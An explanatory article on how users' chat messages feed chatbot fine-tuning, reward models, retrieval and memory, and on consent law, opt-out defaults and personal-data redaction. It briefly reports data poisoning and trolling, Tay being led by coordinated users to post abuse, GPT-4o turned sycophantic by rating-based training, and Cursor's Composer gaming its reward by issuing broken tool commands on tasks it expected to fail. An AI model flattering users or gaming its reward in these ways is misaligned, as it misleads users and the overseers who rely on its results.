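# Screening and governing user-submitted data before a chatbot learns from it

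## How users' messages reach a chatbot's training data, knowledge base and memory

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models. Each model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict the next word of a text. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict words across an enormous body of writing (pre-training), then adjust them until the answers are useful and safe enough to release (post-training). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of training data: public web pages, material from partner companies, and material that users, hired trainers and researchers provide.

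Unlike the other suppliers of data, users are not selected. Anyone with an account can add text, for any reason, and users keep adding it after the model is in service. User-submitted data covers everything users give a chatbot, including messages, files, ratings, corrections, and reactions in later messages. Companies want this data because it shows what people ask for and where the answers fall short, but it also contains medical details, abuse, honest mistakes and attempts at sabotage.

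Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a clinic closes, is told "five o'clock", and replies, "Wrong. Mill Road closes at four on Fridays. I missed my insulin because of you." That message can change later answers through five routes, which differ in whose answers change, how soon, and how hard the change is to undo.

### Training on the conversation

The most direct route is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Engineers collect transcripts, pick or write a good answer for each, and adjust the model's weights slightly to make the words of that answer more probable in similar conversations. With the clinic exchange, a trainer might correct the hour and keep the rest, including the mention of insulin unless someone removed it.

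OpenAI further trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless they opt out, and excludes business customers' conversations by default, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company detaches a chat from the user's ID before using it. This step does not change the text of the message, but Anthropic says it also applies tools to filter or obscure sensitive data.

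Everyone who uses the new model gets the changed weights. One transcript among millions will normally change them very little, though repetition can increase its effect. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of their training text, but it also removes duplicates to reduce the risk of a model repeating that text, which suggests that some risk exists.

The training route is slow. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) extended storage to five years for users who allow training. According to heise's *Opt-out required*, the company's reason was that models then coming out had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier. Training is also the hardest route to reverse, because a model's weights hold no separate record of a chat that could be deleted. When a Claude user switches training off, their chats are kept out of future training runs, but the data stays in runs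 already under way and in models already trained, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

### Training on ratings

Instead of typing a complaint, the user might press the thumbs-down button. That is explicit feedback, and it often acts through a second model. A reward model learns from many such judgments to predict which answers people prefer. In one common recipe, developers fit a score $r$ to each answer so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

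$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds; a lead of two points means about 88%.

The scores then guide the chatbot's own training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes high-rated answers more likely and low-rated ones less likely. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are one signal among several, alongside correctness and safety, and the relative weights of these signals affect the result.

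A thumbs-down carries less information than a written message. It might refer to the closing hour, the tone or the length, and whatever the reward model learns from it can affect answers to unrelated questions from every user. Updates are usually months apart. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year. When OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025, restoring the earlier version took around 24 hours. But restoring an earlier model also removes the update's good changes, and it leaves the stored ratings in place.

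If a user who has opted out of training gives a response a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

### Training on reactions

Asking people for ratings interrupts them, so developers also infer approval or disapproval from what users do or say next. This is called implicit feedback, and the "Wrong" in the clinic message is an example.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, devised a way to learn from such a message with no rating and no reward model. They run the model twice over an answer already given: once with the conversation up to that point, and once with the user's follow-up added to the prompt. For each token (a word or piece of a word) they compare the two probabilities:

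$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns, $x$ the conversation so far, $o$ the follow-up, $y_i$ the token in question and $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it. If the follow-up makes a token less likely, $A_i$ is negative and training lowers that token's probability, whereas training raises the probability if the follow-up makes the token more likely. In one example, a user wants a bare YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and objects. Training on that objection penalizes the surplus words but not the answer itself.

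Researchers trained models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answer quality, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. A smaller model in the same family gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The people in those conversations had been talking to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, while the models trained on them came from other developers, so a user's message in a shared dataset can change the answers of a chatbot that the user never used.

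It is still unclear how much models can learn from users' reactions. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) drew partly on the same collection of chats for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They found that the content of users' feedback helped a model on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. The two teams used different methods, so their findings don't strictly conflict.

This route can be faster than the others. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, turns users' reactions into rewards and releases a new version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours, after testing it for regressions. Cursor said that releasing a version of its code-completion model and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. By the company's own figures, dissatisfied follow-ups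 to Composer fell by 3.13%. If a version turns out to be bad, the operator can restore an older one, as with any model, but at this pace several newer versions may already build on the bad one.

Discarding data can also teach a model bad habits. Cursor at first discarded examples in which its model, Composer, issued a broken command to a tool. Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because broken commands were never penalized. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and counting them as failures.

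### Storage in a knowledge base or memory

A chatbot's answers can change without any change to its weights. Many chatbots search a knowledge base, a store of texts, before they reply. In the usual form of this search, called retrieval, software splits documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds those passages to the model's prompt.

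If the clinic runs a chatbot that accepts corrections, an editor or an automatic rule might add "Mill Road closes at four on Fridays" to the store. Once the software has indexed the entry, anyone whose question retrieves it may get that closing time in the answer. Deleting the entry undoes the change just as fast, provided the operator can find every copy. Finding them requires provenance, a record of who supplied a piece of data, when, and what has happened to it since.

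Memory works on the same principle for one person. It consists of notes that a chatbot keeps about a user or task and rereads in later conversations, and these might include details like the insulin. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Without the user having to ask, OpenAI adds relevant details from earlier conversations to new ones, and a background process it calls "dreaming" builds up the memory from many conversations.

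A saved memory can affect the user's next chat. The user can reverse this, but may have to delete both the memory and the chat it came from, because deleting the memory leaves the chat and deleting the chat may leave the memory. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. If the user's training setting is on, OpenAI may use remembered information to improve its models, which can affect the responses all users get.

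### Microsoft's Tay

The best-known failure of a chatbot among live users is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), published two days later, the developers put in a lot of filtering, ran user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. They had some reason for confidence, since an earlier Microsoft chatbot, XiaoIce, had about 40 million users in China. They chose Twitter because they expected Tay to improve through contact with more people. Within 24 hours, by Microsoft's account, a group of users mounted a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, and Tay tweeted "wildly inappropriate and reprehensible words and images". Microsoft took Tay offline and admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

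Vanian (2016) pointed out in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Microsoft did not explain the oversight. In an email that appeared in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed users for abusing Tay's "commenting skills". The other details come from press reports and commentators.

Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to a press report preserved in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. In many of the nastiest, Tay was copying a user who had told it to "repeat after me", which requires no learning. But according to the same report, Tay also posted offensive tweets that nobody had dictated. For example, when asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied by linking him to Hitler.

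Sources disagree about where those came from. A press commentary in the same AI Incident Database held that Tay first parroted the abuse and then learned to produce it unaided. Tay's website had promised that the bot would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. The personal blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) rejected the learning explanation and blamed poor software testing, but also cited a critic who thought the data Tay started with was already toxic. It is well attested that Tay copied users' abuse and plausible that it also learned from it, though Microsoft's account neither confirms the learning nor rules it out.

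Cleaning the original data could not have prevented the copying, because users wrote their tweets after launch. Tay's developers had built it mainly from anonymised public data, which they had "modeled, cleaned and filtered", according to the website as quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*. When users told Tay to repeat their tweets, the text reached the output without passing through the training data. Tay also had something like a memory, which pre-launch cleaning could not cover either. Press reports from the launch describe recorded conversations that would tailor its speech to each person (Fortune (2016)) and a profile with details such as nickname, ZIP code and relationship status (CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*).

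### Four kinds of trouble

Some of Tay's users set out to cause trouble, but many harmful messages come from people who mean no harm. The clinic message could cause problems in four ways.

A mention of insulin makes a user's message private. If the message is linked to a name or an account, it is also personal data, which is information relating to an identifiable person. For example, the maker of Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, built it from people's private messages. If the message also contains a slur against a receptionist, it is harmful.

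If the owner of a rival clinic sent the message, and four o'clock is a lie meant to turn patients away, it is manipulative. Deliberately putting such material in training data or a knowledge base is called poisoning. Researchers use "troll" for a user who gives careless or deliberately wrong input. Trolls are a particular worry for chatbots designed to keep learning after release, such as BlenderBot 3 (2022), which *Learning through Discernment* (2026) cites among earlier work.

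The user may instead have mistaken a holiday notice for the normal hours. The message is then honest but misleading, and no check on the sender's intentions will catch it. Honest ratings can mislead too. For example, the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

### Measuring a filter

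Several safeguards are filters, programs that flag some items and let the rest through. Imagine 10,000 messages, 200 of them abusive, and a filter with these results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abusive | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,700 | 9,800 |
| Total | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are abusive (150 of 250, or 60%). Recall is the share of abusive items that the filter flags (150 of 200, or 75%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags (100 of 9,800, or about 1%).

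A vendor could truthfully advertise the 1% false positive rate even though two in every five flags are wrong. Precision also depends on how common the abuse is. If only 20 of the 10,000 messages were abusive, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the filter would catch 15 of them and flag about 102 harmless ones, for a precision of 13%. Precision measured on a test set that is half abuse is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic, where abuse may be rare.

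### The order of the safeguards

A message meets the safeguards in roughly this order:

1. Permission decides whether the company may use the conversation at all.
2. Software looks for personal data and deletes it or replaces it with a label, a step known as redaction.
3. Limits on what a trained model retains deal with the details that redaction misses. They take effect later, during training or after it. One of them, differential privacy, puts a mathematical bound on how much one record, or one person's records, can change the model.
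4. Content filters screen out harmful material.
5. Detection of trolls looks for patterns across users and accounts that no single message would reveal.
6. Human reviewers judge samples and doubtful cases.
7. Bias checks test whether the filters and the feedback treat some groups of users worse than others.
8. Developers test the updated model before release and watch it afterwards.
9. Separate controls govern knowledge bases and memory. Text on its way there can skip training altogether, and with it every check that an operator has attached only to training.

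## Permission to use conversations

Companies get permission to train on conversations in two main ways. With opt-in, a company trains on a user's chats only after the user agrees, while with opt-out it uses them until the user objects. Many people never open their settings, so the default largely determines how much data the company gets.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal basis as well as a setting. A legal basis is one of a short list of accepted grounds for using personal data. Three of these grounds matter most for chatbots.

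Consent is the legal ground for opt-in. Before the company uses the data, it has to explain the particular use and get a clear yes, which the user can later withdraw. Contract covers whatever the company must do to deliver the service the user asked for. A chatbot has to process a question to answer it, but it doesn't have to train on the question, so contract is a poor fit for training. Legitimate interests is the usual ground for opt-out. The company doesn't have to ask permission, but it must tell users what it is doing, let them object, and pass a three-step test.

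Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists all three grounds for one chatbot. Google relies on contract to answer queries, on legitimate interests to improve its models with people's chats, and on consent to improve its services with voice and live video recordings. Google can therefore train on typed chats unless the user turns a setting off, but on recordings only if the user turns a setting on. OpenAI also relies on legitimate interests for the personal data in its training material, and so did Meta when it announced its European plans in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024).

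### The three-step test

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained how the test applies to AI models in its December 2024 Opinion 28/2024. The company must first name an interest that is lawful, specific and real, such as making a chatbot's answers more accurate. It must then show that it needs the data for that purpose and couldn't reasonably manage with less. Finally, it must weigh its interest against the rights of the people in the data, considering what they would expect and how well the company protects them.

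The Board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, but it left national regulators to judge each case. Meta overstated this when it welcomed the opinion in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), writing that the Board had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations".

Belgium's regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, judged one such case, about an app for making personalised chatbots, and published its decision on 17 November 2026. In *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, it divided users' conversations into ordinary and sensitive data. The app passed for ordinary data because the regulator found that improving the coherence and relevance of the chatbots' answers was a legitimate aim, training on conversations was necessary for it, users could reasonably expect this, and the company had several safeguards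 in place.

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes information about health, sexual orientation and religious belief, as well as information that lets someone infer them. Companies may use such data only in a few situations. The regulator held that this app needed users' explicit consent and did not have it. It reprimanded the company and gave it four months to comply, after which the company would owe up to €2,000 for each day of delay.

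The clinic message from the previous section contains both ordinary and sensitive information. The complaint about closing hours is ordinary, but "I missed my insulin" suggests that the user has diabetes. A company can't know which messages contain such remarks until it has scanned them, and it can't ask for explicit consent each time one appears. An ordinary opt-out doesn't provide that consent, so in practice the company must either ask every user for it in advance or find the sensitive passages and keep them out of training.

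### Telling users when the company collects the data

A company has to inform people even when it doesn't have to ask for their permission. The EU's highest court clarified this duty in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited comments from the former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It pseudonymised some of the comments, replacing details that directly identified the writers, and passed them to the consulting firm Deloitte. Some of the writers complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would be involved.

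The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and depends on whether that organisation can identify them. It was irrelevant whether Deloitte, which later received the data, could identify them. The Court also held that a person's opinions are by their nature closely linked to that person. But it accepted that pseudonymised data may not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot trace it back to the people concerned.

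The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation's definitions closely follow the GDPR's. Applied to chatbots, the ruling means that a company must still tell users who will receive their chats, even if it removes account names first. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, made this argument about Project Lily, an OpenAI programme in which contractors rate ChatGPT's replies.

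### People who are mentioned but never asked

Suppose the clinic's user had added, "My sister Ana ended up in hospital the same way." The user can agree to the company's terms only on their own behalf. Ana may never learn that the conversation took place, and she has no account from which to opt out. The company can't ask her, since it probably doesn't know which Ana she is. The user's consent therefore can't cover her, however carefully the company words its request.

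Companies rely on other legal grounds for people like Ana. Google, for example, relies on legitimate interests when it processes information about other people to answer a request, such as summarising an email from a named contact. But if the information concerns Ana's health, a legitimate interest isn't enough by itself, for the reason the Belgian regulator gave.

The problem grows when a chatbot can read a user's messages directly. Meta's privacy policy covers what other people tell its AI about a user, including messages the user sent them (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). An AI agent, a chatbot that can act in other programs, may get access to a whole inbox, which puts everyone who has ever written to that inbox in Ana's position.

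The Data Protection Commission, Ireland's privacy regulator, supervises many of the largest technology companies on behalf of the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) reports that several companies, which it does not name, had planned to train models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messaging services. The regulator told them that training on private communications is a serious intrusion on users and non-users alike and breaches the GDPR. The companies committed not to do it.

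The regulator was less absolute about special category data, which companies may use for training only "in full compliance with the GDPR". Several companies have promised not to use it, and talks continue. The regulator also reminded people of their right to opt out of training, so it evidently still accepts opt-out for other kinds of data.

It is less clear what happens when a user copies a friend's message into an ordinary chat by hand. The company receives the same words it would through an agent, but no connection to a messaging service marks them as private.

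### Lee Luda

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, also spelled Iruda, shows what can happen when a company mishandles permission to use conversations. Its maker, Scatter Lab, launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student, and it attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month.

Scatter Lab trained its chatbot on conversations from two of its other apps, Text At and Science of Love. People gave Science of Love their message logs from KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging app, and the app estimated how much the other person liked them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that the company used about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from around 600,000 users. More people than that must have been affected, because each log also contained the messages of someone who had not submitted it.

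Scatter Lab based its claim to have permission on the phrase "new service development", which appeared among the uses of data in the terms that users accepted when they logged in to the apps. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that nobody could have predicted from this phrase that their private messages would go into a chatbot, and that accepting the terms was not explicit consent.

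The company also did not delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the training data. Lee Luda chose each reply from a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, rather than composing it word by word as current chatbots do. Users therefore read sentences that real women had written to somebody else, and some replies contained people's names and home addresses. Scatter Lab had also published 1,431 messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The messages revealed 22 first names and 34 locations, along with people's gender and relationships, and stayed online from October 2019 to January 2021.

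Lee Luda soon began making racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. Users had supplied much of the abuse from Microsoft's Tay after its launch, but Scatter Lab said Lee Luda's remarks came from the original data, which the company had not fully filtered. This explanation is plausible because Lee Luda repeated stored messages, which would include any offensive ones left in the data.

In April 2021 the commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations. That was about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users. The violations included misusing the messages, keeping the data of people who had closed their accounts, collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent, and processing information about people's sex lives without separate consent (Jo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation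 Theft'*). The commission's chairman said that even the experts had disagreed about the case.

Some of those users sued, and the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favour on 12 June 2025. Scatter Lab argued that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently, and that training the chatbot was "scientific research", which is exempt from the consent requirement. The court rejected both defences and awarded up to 400,000 won per person, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, which lists the case as under appeal. The research defence had wider implications, because almost any company that trains a model could describe its work as research. At the maximum award, damages for about 260 plaintiffs would exceed the regulator's penalty.

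### Enforcement in Europe and the United States

In November 2024 Italy's data protection regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because it found that the company had no legal basis for training its models. A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without examining whether the accusations were true, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains. The court held that Italy should have passed the case to Ireland, whose regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base in February 2024. Under the GDPR, a company with such a base answers to one lead regulator for its activities across the EU.

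Whether OpenAI had a legal basis is therefore still an open question, now for the Irish regulator to pursue. Canadian regulators, applying their own law, found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close*. European law may become more favourable to the companies, since PPC Land notes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to clarify that training AI can be a legitimate interest.

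David Evan Harris, who teaches AI ethics at the University of California, Berkeley, told PolitiFact that people in the United States have no standardised legal right to opt out of AI training, because no federal rules cover it. PolitiFact also found that a form circulating online as a way to opt out of Meta's training instead let people report answers from Meta's AI that contained their personal information.

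The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act gives children under 13 more protection. A service aimed at them, or one that knows a user is under 13, must get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects the child's personal data. When the Federal Trade Commission revised its rules under the act in 2025, it took the position that passing a child's data to another company for AI training requires separate consent from the parent.

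For adults, the main federal safeguard is the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission warned in February 2024 that a company could violate this ban by quietly rewriting its terms so that it can use people's data for AI, especially data it has already collected. The warning applies to how companies change their terms, so a company can still use an opt-out system if it announces it openly from the start.

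### What the four largest companies do by default

Until August 2025, Anthropic used consumer chats for training only if the user had turned on a setting that allowed it. It then publicly announced that existing users had until 8 October to accept new terms and choose whether to allow training, and that they would have to choose to continue using Claude after that date. New users choose when they sign up. Anthropic described this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classed it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy lets Anthropic use chats unless the user turns the setting off.

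Both descriptions are accurate. A mandatory choice gives people better notice than a setting they have to look for, but if someone clicks through without reading, their conversations end up in the training data. The change applied to old conversations only if the user resumed them.

Meta's system is the least clear. The company continually adds people's conversations with its AI to its training data, and acknowledges that these may include names and other personal details. In the EU it offers a form for objecting. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection advised in 2025 that people who use the chatbot cannot keep those conversations out of training, yet Meta's form covers "your interactions with AI at Meta features". Objecting late may not help much. Ísland.is, the Icelandic government's information site, warned users in *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence* that Meta would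 treat silence as approval and that content might be impossible to remove once it was in the training data.

The table below draws mainly on the companies' own pages, including OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Meta's *Privacy Policy*. It covers personal accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate terms for business customers.

| Company | Default | How to opt out | How long it keeps chats | Effect on past chats |
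|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On for Free, Plus and Pro | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Saved chats stay in the history until deleted; temporary chats up to 30 days | The opt-out applies to new conversations |
| Anthropic | User must choose; on unless disabled | Turn off "Help Improve our AI models" | Up to 5 years for training if on; deleted chats go within 30 days if off | Excluded from future training runs, but not from current runs or finished models |
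| Google | Trains on typed chats while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours if off; up to 3 years if a person reviewed the chat | Applies to future chats; users can delete old ones, except those already reviewed |
| Meta | Trains on conversations with its AI | Objection form in the EU | No fixed period; decided case by case | Content already used may be impossible to remove |

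Companies may still use some conversations after a user turns the training setting off. OpenAI may train on conversations that the user has rated. Google also makes an exception for feedback. When a user sends feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of that user's chats, and trained staff may review them. Anthropic may use conversations flagged by its safety software to improve its internal safety models.

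A user may also have to change more than one setting. Besides its main setting, "Improve the model for everyone", OpenAI has separate ones for voice and for additional material from Codex, its programming tool. Even when the main setting is off, OpenAI may use conversations from its Daybreak programme, which gives approved users help with sensitive security work. A cautious user who turns off only the main setting could reasonably believe that it covers everything.

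### What users expect

Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States in 2025. 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for emails. Still, 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, and 27% had used it for mental health support. Most did not seem to be relying on a promise of secrecy. When asked whether their chats would stay private, they leaned towards disagreement, with an average answer of 40 on a scale from 0 to 100.

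The researchers then tested which details make a use of chat data acceptable. Each participant read 30 short stories in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations with an organisation, and rated how appropriate this was from 0 to 100. The stories varied at random in seven respects, including who received the chats, for what purpose, and whether the user had agreed.

Collecting the data without telling the user lowered the rating by about 4 points compared with asking for consent in advance. Leaving personal details in lowered it by 2 points. There was no detectable difference in ratings between a hospital and a big technology company as the recipient, or between research and advertising as the purpose.

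Tran and colleagues emphasised the value of asking first, but in their results, informing users without asking them scored only 0.4 points below asking, a difference well within chance. On this evidence, an opt-out system with clear notice would bother people about as much as an opt-in system, and both would bother them less than not being told.

However, the estimated rating was about 41, below the neutral point of 50, even when the organisation had asked for consent, anonymised the chats and removed personal details. The stories described sharing chats with an outside organisation, and people may feel differently about ChatGPT's own maker using them. The participants were more often male, Democratic and college-educated than Americans in general.

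### The case for opt-out and the case for opt-in

The companies defend opt-out by arguing that conversations make the product better for everyone. OpenAI says that exposure to real problems makes its models more accurate and safer. Anthropic says that chats help it build detectors that catch more harmful content and flag fewer harmless conversations. Meta argues that a model needs varied examples of dialects, local knowledge and the ways different countries use sarcasm. An opt-in system might supply too few of these examples, and the people who opt in might differ from those who don't.

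Critics reply that a company can infer very little about what a person wants from their silence, especially if that person can't judge what they are allowing. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, made this point in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), saying that once chats go into training, outsiders don't know what the companies remove or how they clean the data. Wrongly assuming consent is also harder to correct than failing to ask for it, because a user who was never asked can still agree later, but a conversation can't be taken back out of a finished model.

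The case for using everyone's chats by default depends largely on how many conversations a company needs. In the experiment described in the previous section, 14,000 conversations were enough to improve a model measurably. Tran and colleagues cite a figure of more than 400 million weekly ChatGPT users by early 2025. If only 1% had opted in, OpenAI could still have drawn on 4 million people. It is therefore hard to argue that training requires everyone's chats for widely spoken languages and common tasks. Companies have a better case for default use with small languages and rare problems, where 1% of users might be a few hundred people.

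## Finding and removing personal data

A company with permission to use a conversation still has to deal with the names, addresses and account numbers in it. Scatter Lab left such details in the training data for its chatbot Lee Luda, which repeated some of them to strangers. Redacting conversations before training is meant to prevent this.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of leading developers' privacy policies, found that some developers didn't disclose any step for removing identifying details from chats.

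### How much personal data chats contain

Estimates range from about a fifth of conversations to more than 70% of queries, largely because researchers count different things.

The highest figure comes from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models, whose users got free access in return for sharing their chats. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues ran a commercial Microsoft detector on a sample of the English conversations and found personal data in over 70% of queries (*Trust No Bot*, 2024). WildChat's makers had already cleaned the collection with Presidio, Microsoft's free redaction tool, which often missed details in unusual formats. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that they cleaned it again after researchers told them what remained. But the 70% includes the names of characters in stories, which WildChat users request very often, so it overstates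 how many users revealed something about a real person.

Other researchers asked people to donate their ChatGPT histories and used a language model to identify messages that revealed personal information. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 donors had disclosed personal data in 35% of their conversations and 22% of their turns. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports explicit personal information about health in 21% of about 180,000 conversations. These figures are rough. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the model's judgments on personal data matched those of human annotators 79% of the time.

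A lot of this data appears in requests unrelated to the user's private life. Mireshghallah and colleagues detected personal data in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Someone who wants a letter translated pastes in the whole letter, and a programmer may paste in a file that starts with its author's name and email address. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found personal data in more than half of the conversations about drafting emails or finding a job. In emails especially, the details often belong to someone other than the user. Personal data can also end up in a chatbot's memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found it in 28% of the ChatGPT memories it examined.

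Most of the personal information people reveal doesn't look like an identifier. Of the messages that Zaman and Garimella flagged, 25% concerned work or education, 19% lifestyle and habits, and 12% the user's mood or personality. Personal identifiers and account credentials, the two categories closest to what redaction tools are built to detect, together made up less than 4%.

### Pattern rules, named-entity models and language models

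The oldest detectors use pattern rules. A rule might flag any ten digits grouped like a phone number, or any sixteen digits that pass the arithmetic check built into bank card numbers. Some rules also require a nearby word such as "call" or "card". Rules are fast, and an engineer can see why a rule flagged something. They work well on identifiers with a fixed format. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), rules scored between 88% and 100% on bank cards, email addresses and several kinds of official number.

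Those percentages are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A detector needs both to score well. With a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2, F1 is only 0.33.

Rules can't list every possible name, so many tools add a named-entity model. Engineers train it on text in which people have marked the names of persons, places and organisations, and it learns to recognise new names from the words around them. Presidio combines rules with such a model, but it can still make many errors on unfamiliar material. On transcripts of mathematics tutoring, one version of Presidio had a recall of 0.747 and a precision of 0.254, according to *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026). About three in four of its redactions removed something harmless, often mathematical notation that it had mistaken for identifiers.

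Language-model detectors use much more of the context. An operator can ask a general-purpose model to list the personal details in a text, or can use a smaller model that does nothing but label them. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, compared five detectors on the same 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages:

| Detector | Method | F1 | Recall on the most sensitive details |
|---|---|---:|---:|
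| Presidio | Rules and a named-entity model | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | Small model that searches for whatever categories the operator names | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Small model that labels eight fixed categories | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | General-purpose model | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General-purpose model | 0.636 | 0.77 |

The most sensitive details included health, religion, criminal records and dates of birth. Presidio found 2% of partial details, such as initials or the last four digits of a number, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Some of the gap is because the test covered 51 types of detail, far more than Presidio or Privacy Filter has categories for.

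Which model detects personal data better depends on the text. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found that GPT-4o beat Privacy Filter on medical questions (F1 of 0.702 against 0.464) but lost to it on a general set of artificial examples (0.543 against 0.855).

Using a general-purpose model to check every message for personal data is slow and expensive, and if another company hosts the model, the operator has to send that company the data it wants to protect. One solution is to have a small model scan everything and pass only suspicious text to a larger one. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) presents a detector for this first stage. The detector processed text 2 to 10 times as fast as three larger detectors. When every detector was set to flag few ordinary WildChat conversations, it had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons.

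A detector's score depends partly on how the test defines personal data. In the same work, Hsu and Berlin wrote strict definitions for 12 kinds of identifier and had a language model relabel two standard test sets. In one set, the model rejected 59% to 86% of the original labels in five categories. For example, the original labels marked the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. When two other language models judged a sample of the disputed cases, they chose the new labels only about 70% of the time.

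### How Privacy Filter works

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 for anyone to download, adapt and use commercially. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so text doesn't have to leave the operator's machine. OpenAI (2026) describes its design and tests in the accompanying model card.

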